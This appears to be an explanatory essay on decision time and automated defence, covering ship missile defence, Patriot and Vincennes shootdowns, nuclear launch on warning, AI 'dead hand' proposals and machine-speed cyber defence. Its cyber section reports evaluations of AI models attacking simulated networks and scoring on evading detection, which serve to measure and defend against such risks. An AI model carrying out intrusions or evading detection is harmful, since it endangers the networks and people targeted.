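Radar beams travel almost straight while the sea curves away beneath them, so a low missile stays hidden until it crosses the radar's horizon. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the horizon is at

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*(radar) + √*h*(missile))

The figure 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius and allows for air normally bending the beam slightly downwards. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. The table compares this with the distance for a missile at 100 metres.

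| | Missile at 100 m | Missile at 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance when it crosses the horizon | 60 km | 28 km |
| Time to impact at 300 m/s | 199 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Time to impact at 900 m/s | 66 seconds | 31 seconds |

Only part of the time between a missile crossing the horizon and reaching the ship is available for a decision. Suppose the ship needs 5 seconds to detect the missile and establish its track, and its crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The interceptor takes 3 seconds to launch and 5 to reach that distance. A missile flying 5 metres above the sea reaches the same point 75 seconds after crossing the horizon if it flies at 300 metres a second, and 25 seconds after if it flies at 900. Subtracting the 13 seconds for detection, launch and interception leaves 62 seconds to identify the slower missile and decide whether to fire, and 12 for the faster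 one. Allowing time for a second shot in case the first misses might take another 10 seconds, leaving 52 seconds for the slower missile and 2 for the faster one.

An alert officer with 52 seconds could approve a shot at one slow missile. He could not do it in 2 seconds, and he would struggle if four slow missiles arrived together. A person would nearly always be too slow to approve firing the Phalanx gun. If Phalanx starts hitting its target at 1.5 kilometres, it has 5 seconds against the slow missile and 1.7 seconds against the fast one. It can fire about 125 rounds in those 1.7 seconds.

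The formula applies to normal atmospheric conditions. Layers of warm or moist air over the sea can bend radar beams much more, or leave gaps in the coverage. CIMSEC, a forum for naval writers, reports that American warships did not account for key environmental data when they came under missile fire in the Red Sea, which added to the surprise.

### Who shortened the deadline

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-built Styx missiles, which flew at a height of 100 metres or more and somewhat below the speed of sound. The Exocet that fatally damaged the British destroyer Sheffield in 1982 flew at a similar speed but only a few metres above the sea. In the same decade the Soviet Union introduced the Moskit, which flies low at more than twice the speed of sound. These changes, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, cut the warning time from over three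 minutes to about half a minute.

Ship defences developed alongside anti-ship missiles. The US Navy put the first Aegis radar on a test ship in 1973, and the Naval Sea Systems Command links the system to the growing threat from Soviet anti-ship missiles. Phalanx underwent sea trials in 1977 and entered production in 1978.

Over decades the deadline is endogenous, because rival states chose to build missiles that fly lower and faster, partly to beat each other's defences. It is still effectively exogenous for the crew under attack, since nothing they do after the missile crosses the horizon will slow it down.

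Like a ship under missile attack, a market maker in the race between trading firms cannot lengthen its own deadline, but its speed shortens the time its rivals have. A faster Phalanx gun does not directly shorten the time an enemy crew has, because it can hit only what comes close to the ship. Better defences do have slower, indirect effects. They give missile designers a reason to aim for more speed, and they may make an admiral more willing to send ships close to a hostile coast.

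Navies can gain time before an attack. A radar on an aircraft at 5,000 metres can detect the same low missile from about 300 kilometres, which gives more than five minutes' warning even at 900 metres a second. A ship can also stay further from shore, if its mission allows. Decoys may draw a missile away without anyone shooting at it, but the crew must also launch them in time, and some ships automate the launch. Automated defences are meant for the missiles that get past these measures.

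Leaving the automation off is also risky. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocets at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot does on land roughly what Aegis does at sea, and its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best evidence of how such a system can go wrong. Its main task there was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

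The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though a much narrower set would have fitted the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a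 second identification signal, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The US inquiry put more weight on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and concluded that the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense".

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The British board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the delay might have killed them if a real missile had been coming, and they could not both wait for a reclassification and defend themselves against a real missile within the minute.

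On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after two batteries and a command centre each mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch. There were people in the loop in all three places, but they took each other's mistaken identifications as confirmation that they were right.

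The Defense Science Board attributes both losses partly to a mismatch between the system and the war. Engineers had designed a largely automatic protocol for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. Patriots wrongly shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, they destroyed two friendly aircraft while engaging nine missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that said officers' skills in tracking aircraft had declined because they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years.

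### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew decided to fire even though the ship's Aegis system had the correct data.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. An operator picked up an identification signal associated with F-14 fighters, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and reported the airliner as an F-14. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. According to the main inquiry report in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain decided to fire 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first became aware of a possible threat. The general who reviewed the report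 thought that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing through 12,000 feet in the last minute at about 380 knots. One crew member kept reporting that it was descending, reportedly shouting by the end, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack rejects data that do not fit. The officer advising the captain passed the report on without checking his own display. Another officer had called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

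The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system. The reviewing general thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided whether the captain fired, because the aircraft was still approaching and still silent. Their verdict on the captain deserves some caution, because they were American officers judging an American crew and they found no culpable conduct. Their finding about the altitude is more credible, since it contradicts the ship's own report.

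Poor design made the human error easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended changing the displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that the causes of such accidents can go back decades, to software that contractors developed with little input from the people who would use it.

Automating the decision to fire would have saved the airliner only if the system had been given a good rule. A rule limited to fast objects just above the sea would have excluded an airliner at 12,000 feet, but one as broad as the Patriot criteria of 2003 might have allowed the system to fire at it. Human control did not save the airliner either, because the person in charge was under pressure and relying on a false report.

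### The limits, and where they are loosening

Four limits make automatic defences of this kind easier to accept than most autonomous weapons:

- They have one task, which is to stop things that are about to hit what they protect.
- Their targets are mostly inanimate. If a gun destroys an incoming missile by mistake, nobody dies on the missile.
- They stay on a ship or a trailer and cover the area around it, so other forces can learn where it is dangerous to fly.
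- A crew is present that chooses when to switch them on and can switch them off.

Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, thought a ban on autonomous weapons might reasonably exempt systems whose only purpose is to protect human life by hitting incoming munitions. Such systems still make mistakes. In 1991 the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett fired at decoy material that the battleship Missouri had released. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

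The limit on targets has loosened most. The Block 1B version of Phalanx, which the Navy first installed in 1999, can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. The argument from speed is weaker for boats and helicopters, because they are slower than missiles and usually have people in them. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer RTX, Block 1B has control stations where operators can identify a target visually before engaging it, which suggests that the designers recognised this difference. The US Army also uses Phalanx on land against rockets and mortar shells. Sauer sees a grey area in automatic weapons that fire back at the source of a shell or at people crossing a border, since they no longer aim only at munitions.

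Comparing Phalanx with other weapons can also stretch the argument from speed beyond its limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Phalanx alongside the Harpy, a loitering munition that flies over enemy territory until it finds a radar to attack. The 31-second calculation does not justify the Harpy's autonomy, because the Harpy seeks out its targets, with no crew beside it and no incoming attack to stop.

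According to The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, US policy currently requires autonomous weapons to be designed to confine each engagement to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update that policy within 90 days and then review it every year, to keep pace with AI. The memorandum does not itself loosen any limit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports regular revision but argues that it will matter only if the defence department also updates its definition of an "autonomous weapon system".

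## Nuclear warning time and automated retaliation

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on evidence that an attack is under way, before any enemy warhead has landed. Unlike a ship's gun, which fires within seconds to stop an incoming missile, a nuclear launch cannot stop the missiles already in the air. The United States keeps this option so that its land-based missiles can leave their silos before an attack destroys them. A president who wanted to use it would have only minutes to decide.

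### From the first alarm to a launch order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons if Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the long-range missiles that both countries keep on land.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles |
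| 4 | Warning teams must say how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | If their confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
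| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses a response and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

The president has 7 of the 30 minutes to deliberate. Detection, notification and the briefing take the first 10, and sending the order and firing the missiles take another 10. No time is left over, since the last ICBMs leave in the same minute that the first Russian warheads may land. The radars are the main check on the satellites, but they may confirm the attack only two minutes before the president has to choose. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, in both exercises and real events.

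Other estimates differ by a few minutes. Blair, a former launch officer, estimated in The Japan Times' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates 2 or 3 minutes at best, after the time needed to confirm that the attack is real.

### Why silos set the deadline

Only the ICBMs need an order by the 17th minute. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after warheads have hit the United States, and bombers start attacking after 8 to 12 hours. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that silo missiles cannot be moved to safety when the warning comes.

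A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, a time largely fixed by physics. That flight time becomes a deadline for the president only because the attack may destroy some US missiles when it arrives. Those missiles are vulnerable because the United States keeps them in silos and Russia has enough warheads to threaten the silos.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *W* the extra loss from waiting if it is real, and *F* the loss from firing if it is false. Firing at once is better only if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* must be above *F*/(*F* + *W*). If *W* equals *F*, a leader should fire as soon as the alarm is more likely real than not. If most of the country's weapons would survive an attack, as in Schelling's remedy for haste, and *W* is therefore only a nineteenth of *F*, *p* has to be above 95 per cent.

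The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) quotes a critique from the Carter administration that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that a president could delay the response because submarines might survive an attack and bombers could leave their bases early, although some analysts think that launching under attack was the dominant option in the Cold War. Chambers and colleagues write that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launching under attack, and they expect strong pressure to fire only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy most of the US force.

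Submarines do not remove every reason to hurry, because their crews need orders. An attack on Washington could kill the president, and an attack on the communications network could leave his successor unable to reach the submarines. A president who feared either might want to give the launch order while he still could. Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend stronger communications as well as survivable weapons.

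### The case for keeping prompt launch

The same study argues against giving up the option to launch during an attack. If Russia knew that US missiles would stay in their silos, it could be more confident of destroying them. The possibility that they will launch in time makes a first strike less attractive, and so does the risk that a president with minutes to decide will respond with hundreds of warheads. Removing the silos altogether would let an attacker concentrate on a small number of bomber and submarine bases, whereas it now has to hit hundreds of separate targets spread over a vast area.

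Critics of launch on warning often propose de-alerting, which means physically altering missiles so that nobody can fire them for hours or days. Chambers and colleagues object that both sides would rush to reverse the change in a crisis, and that each might be tempted to strike before the other had finished. They also expect that crews who no longer train for a quick launch will lose their skills. In a 2010 review, the Pentagon raised the same concern about a race to restore the missiles.

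The worry about a race is serious because a measure meant to give leaders time could give them a reason to hurry at the worst moment. A country content to rely on submarines already at sea would have less reason to rush its silo missiles back into service, so the worry is weaker in that case. The wider argument involves comparing two dangers that the study calls extremely unlikely, a Russian attempt to disarm the United States and a massive American launch on a false alarm. Nobody can measure either probability. The researchers relied on interviews with 33 experts, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and they admit that many of their conclusions are subjective.

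They identify training senior advisers as a cheaper way to help. Most advisers have hardly practised for a nuclear decision, and training them would let a president make better use of the minutes available. Better sensors would add little in a large attack, because even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) fear that new Russian and Chinese weapons will further shorten the warning of a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, but ICBMs cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, may hit its target six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles may arrive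 with no warning. If these weapons could cripple the command system before anyone ordered a response, an enemy might no longer believe that retaliation was certain.

Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggest that the United States may need an automated system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. The system would detect an attack, select the matching approved response and order the launch. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, sums this up as giving AI "control over the launch button". That is accurate about the final order, but it leaves out the president's role in choosing the responses.

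They also discuss three alternatives. The first is a force that can absorb a surprise attack, for instance with ICBMs on trucks and trains. They grant that it might deter an enemy, but object that it would mean accepting many American deaths, perhaps including the country's leaders, and radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The objection about deaths is weaker than it looks, because automated retaliation would not save the people the incoming warheads hit either, and both approaches protect Americans only by deterring the attack.

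The second alternative is to strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. The third is to place missiles near an adversary's borders so that its leaders have less time too. Lowther and McGiffin hope both sides would then find the danger intolerable and negotiate, as they believe happened before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. If the talks failed, the adversary would have the same short deadline and the same argument for automation.

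Five years later, the pair refined the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. The system would normally run in a manual mode, processing warnings faster and showing the president which response he had preferred when considering such an attack in peacetime. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

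Rehearsing the decision in peacetime is sensible with or without the automatic mode. Agreement between algorithms offers less protection than it seems to. If three algorithms each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion cases. But algorithms that read the same satellite data could share an error. Radar is a better check because it works differently, but in Blair's timeline it first detects the missiles 10 minutes after launch. A system with a shorter deadline might have to act before radar could confirm the attack.

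### What the critics answered

O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that the new weapons have not changed much. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides to its target after a rocket launches it, is slower over a long route than an ordinary ICBM, so leaders have more time, even if they cannot tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach an inland command centre in Nebraska. Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and the United States responded by spreading its leadership over several fixed and mobile sites.

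The flight times support much of this. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, and the American silos are further than that from the open ocean. The six-minute warning is therefore a problem mainly for Washington and other places near the coast. A submarine-launched missile that could reach the silos in 15 minutes would be more troublesome. Even without any deliberation, the steps in Blair's timeline take 20 minutes from the enemy's launch to the departure of the last ICBM, so the missile would arrive as the first ICBMs were leaving. The National Security Archive describes a Strategic Air Command history from as early as 1968 that recommended firing on warning as the best military answer to this danger.

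O'Brien also objects that an automated system would have unreliable data. In the run-up to a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks that carry their data. The program Lowther and McGiffin mention, which mastered the board game Go, did not face this problem because both players in Go can see every piece. O'Brien would use AI to sort intelligence and leave the decision to people. In 1962, American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship that pointed to nuclear warheads in Cuba, but they did not make the connection until the crisis was over. Software that made it sooner would have given leaders better information while leaving the decisions to them.

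He also lists cheaper ways to keep control of the weapons, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarines could carry sealed letters telling their captains what to do if the government no longer exists. The letters would allow retaliation after the president's death and still leave captains days or weeks to find out what had happened. These measures would not deal with every surprise attack on Washington, but together with the submarines they would provide most of what an automatic launch could.

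### Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin cite a Soviet precedent called Perimeter, which they believe still operates. The best-known accounts of it come from interviews with former Soviet officers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) compares these accounts.

1. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership activates it.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, shaking ground and air pressure watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
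3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to stop arrives within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system gives launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

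On this description, a person still makes the final decision, but that person is junior and has probably lost contact with all his superiors. However, some former officials say the Soviet Union studied or developed such a system but never put it into service. Others say it was active but are vague about how much of it was automatic.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which is odd if its purpose was to frighten the Americans. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence the Soviet leadership. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel that he must use his missiles or lose them. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to find out whether the warning is true. Lowther and McGiffin largely accept this explanation, but they think Perimeter was also meant to deter attacks on Soviet leaders.

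Perimeter is a poor precedent for the proposed American system. As described, it acts only after detecting nuclear explosions and then losing contact with the high command, so a false satellite alarm alone could not set it off. Its automation gives leaders more time to decide. The American system in automatic mode would respond to a warning, using automation to meet a short deadline. Perimeter would still be dangerous if an accidental explosion coincided with a communications failure during a crisis. Leaders can also count on it to retaliate only if they expect the officers in the bunker to obey, so the human check that makes it safer also makes retaliation less certain.

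### The Petrov alarm

In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was responsible for alerting the leadership to an American attack. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed the word "launch", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. Petrov later said that he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and had a funny feeling in his gut. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

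The Petrov episode shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong, and that a person may doubt an alarm for reasons nobody programmed into the machine. It does not prove that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because the leadership would still have had to decide, and much of the story rests on his own account. It also does not show that people can generally be relied on to resist a mistaken machine, since the Patriot crews in Iraq failed to do so. Another careful officer, facing the same 50/50 odds, might have reported an attack.

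The satellite had measured a flash, but the screen reported a launch. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if the screen had reported only the flash, the officer would have had to interpret it, which takes longer but makes it harder to mistake a computer's conclusion for a fact.

American warning systems have also raised false alarms. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of an attack. Chambers and colleagues report that staff recognised every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. This record is reassuring about the staff, but they needed time to recognise the errors, and an automatic launch could remove that time.

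### Why insecure states may automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack gains little from a faster response, so it has no reason to risk an accident. But if a state expects a first strike to destroy its weapons or cut off its leaders, it may decide the risk is worth taking. Such a state has a large *W* in the calculation above, so it will act on weaker evidence.

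They see signs of this in China, citing 2018 research that found Chinese officials worried more about their warning systems missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which is American officials' main worry. China was investing in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner. Perimeter also fits the argument. But a few cases from secretive governments are weak evidence, and they don't show whether the motive was fear of a first strike or something else, such as a leader's distrust of his own generals.

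Software can also reinforce the fear that leads governments to adopt it. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' suspicions, and the program's results then seemed to confirm those suspicions. This happened over years, so a few more minutes to decide would not have helped the leaders.

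If the argument is right, a country can make its rival more likely to automate by threatening the rival's forces, for example with better ways to track submarines and mobile missiles. O'Brien thinks Russia built several of its new weapons because it feared that American precision weapons and missile defences would make a first strike possible. Lowther and McGiffin cite those weapons as a reason for the United States to automate. This is another security dilemma, which either government could ease by threatening the other's retaliatory forces less.

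### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He explained that neither country was about to hand control to AI, and that the principle was "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

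The statement sets a useful norm but does not settle the hardest cases. Perimeter would probably comply, because an officer in the bunker makes the final choice. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that their automatic mode also complies, since the president picks the responses and switches the system on. A stricter reading would require a person to decide after the attack has begun and after seeing the evidence. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Both countries could still let AI assess the warning, and a president with seven minutes might have little else on which to base a decision.

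## Cyber defence at machine speed

Computer networks are under attack all the time, unlike nuclear forces, which have never had to respond to a real nuclear attack. In 2026 many people in the security industry used the argument from speed, saying that defensive software must act without waiting for a person because attackers with AI can break into a network and spread through it within minutes, while human analysts take hours or days to respond.

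Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells security alerts, told a trade conference in June that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail" (Infosecurity Magazine). In March the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton said that security teams take days to deal with an intrusion and weeks to patch software flaws, according to ExecutiveBiz's summary of its report. In September another specialist, Yagub Rahimov, warned that human-led defences might struggle against swarms of AI attackers, but he saw no need to panic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*).

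The detailed proposals are more modest than the slogans. Slowik wants AI to gather and summarise evidence faster, but expects people to keep making the decisions. Booz Allen wants software to take some actions by itself, such as cutting a machine off from the network, but only those that managers have approved in advance. Neither proposal would hand the defence of a network to a general-purpose AI agent.

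### Three clocks

Talk of "machine speed" can refer to any of three intervals:

- Time to exploit runs from the discovery of a flaw to an attacker's first use of it.
- Breakout time runs from an intruder's first entry to his arrival on a second machine.
- Containment time runs from the first alert to the moment the defenders cut the intruder off.

A defender who relies on catching intruders must keep containment time shorter than breakout time. Time to exploit matters before a break-in, because it limits how long a company has to fix a flaw.

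Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, estimates the average time to exploit in its yearly report, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, and The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* reports that it has since fallen to minus seven days. The count starts when a patch comes out, because outsiders rarely know when an attacker discovered the flaw, so a negative average means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch.

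Patching quickly is still useful when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus seven days, but a company that installs patches within two weeks is safe from the second attack. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 before a patch existed. Three more exploited it afterwards, and prompt patching could have stopped only those three.

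The security company CrowdStrike (2026), the usual source for breakout time, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as a 65 per cent increase in speed over the previous year, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Admin By Request's *Beating the 29-Minute Clock* puts the 2018 average at more than four and a half hours. The average excludes intrusions that never spread beyond the first machine.

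Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*. This figure does not measure how quickly attackers spread through a network. Mandiant explains that the first group increasingly works directly with the second instead of selling the access on underground markets, so much of the fall may come from this change in how criminals do business rather than from faster hacking.

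Microsoft describes a case in which its Defender software isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first serious alert, without anyone at QNET having to act. The software spent 102 of those seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response, and 12 isolating the computer. Microsoft presumably chose a case that reflects well on its product, and one success doesn't show how long containment takes on average.

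Containment time is also different from dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays on a network before anyone notices. Faster containment does not help against an intruder nobody has detected. The median dwell time Mandiant reported rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of long-running espionage and North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences.

All three companies sell defences, and the attacks they see are not a random sample. Mandiant's report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but companies usually call investigators when something has gone badly wrong. These figures show that some attacks move too fast for a person to stop, but they are a less reliable guide to what a typical company faces.

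### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and does not sell cyber defences, estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete without help. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every 8 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The two models did so well on the longest tasks that the tests could no longer measure their limits, though only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

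These results measure how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself, not how fast it works. A 12-hour task is one that takes a human expert 12 hours, but a model might need ten minutes or a whole day. The results therefore do not give a breakout time for AI attackers.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7. The corporate attack would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 and completed the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI has since reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol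 finished the corporate range in 7 of 10.

A range is much easier to attack than a well-run company. AISI's ranges are small, and the model starts with access to the network. The ranges have no defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but the ranges it used to compare models again in July still had no defenders.

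A September test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, suggests that defences still make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. A model that gets much better at finding flaws but no better at hiding may still set off the alarms that an automatic defence needs.

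### Hutchins's reply

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks talk of machine speed is mostly marketing. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) points out that attackers automated their work long before modern AI. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

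At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 1,000 in 85 seconds. No analyst could have kept up in 2003, and a language model would not have helped much. Hutchins estimates that today's models would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to read attack data as long as his article. But Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer appeared, and patched machines were safe however fast the worm spread. WannaCry also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

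Unlike worms, many ransomware attacks are run by a person who works from one machine to the next. Hutchins accepts that these attacks are getting faster but sees little evidence that AI is the cause. The breakout times CrowdStrike reports were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He also argues that faster analysis would not speed up the slowest step. In many companies, the analysts who spot an intruder have no authority to remove him, and other departments must first discuss what to do. If that discussion takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29, the response comes too late even if software analyses the alert in a millisecond.

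flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post that agrees with Hutchins's remedies, attacks his evidence. He accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses its claim, in the same press release, that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose by 89 per cent. The first objection is only partly fair, because a company can time an intruder more easily than it can tell whether he used AI. But the post is right that nobody can check Hutchins's claim, based on his own work inside criminal infrastructure, that such attacks are rare. It also cites logs that OALABS published in June of an amateur who used commercial AI tools to breach at least 14 companies.

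Hutchins also relies on the April result from AISI's range, when Mythos Preview failed in 7 of 10 attempts. By the time he wrote in September, AISI had reported that the later version succeeded in 6 of 10. His case for prevention holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on how many criminals use AI. Steve Wallin of IBM, which sells AI security products, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He thinks AI-assisted attacks make prevention and recovery more urgent than ever (Townsend, 2026, *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*).

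### Taking away the deadline

Patching a flaw stops attacks that rely on it, however fast they are. It cannot help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Defenders can reduce that risk by searching for flaws themselves, and AI can help them search without acting on its own. When AISI used several recent models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, every model found something worth fixing. People could then check the findings and decide what to change.

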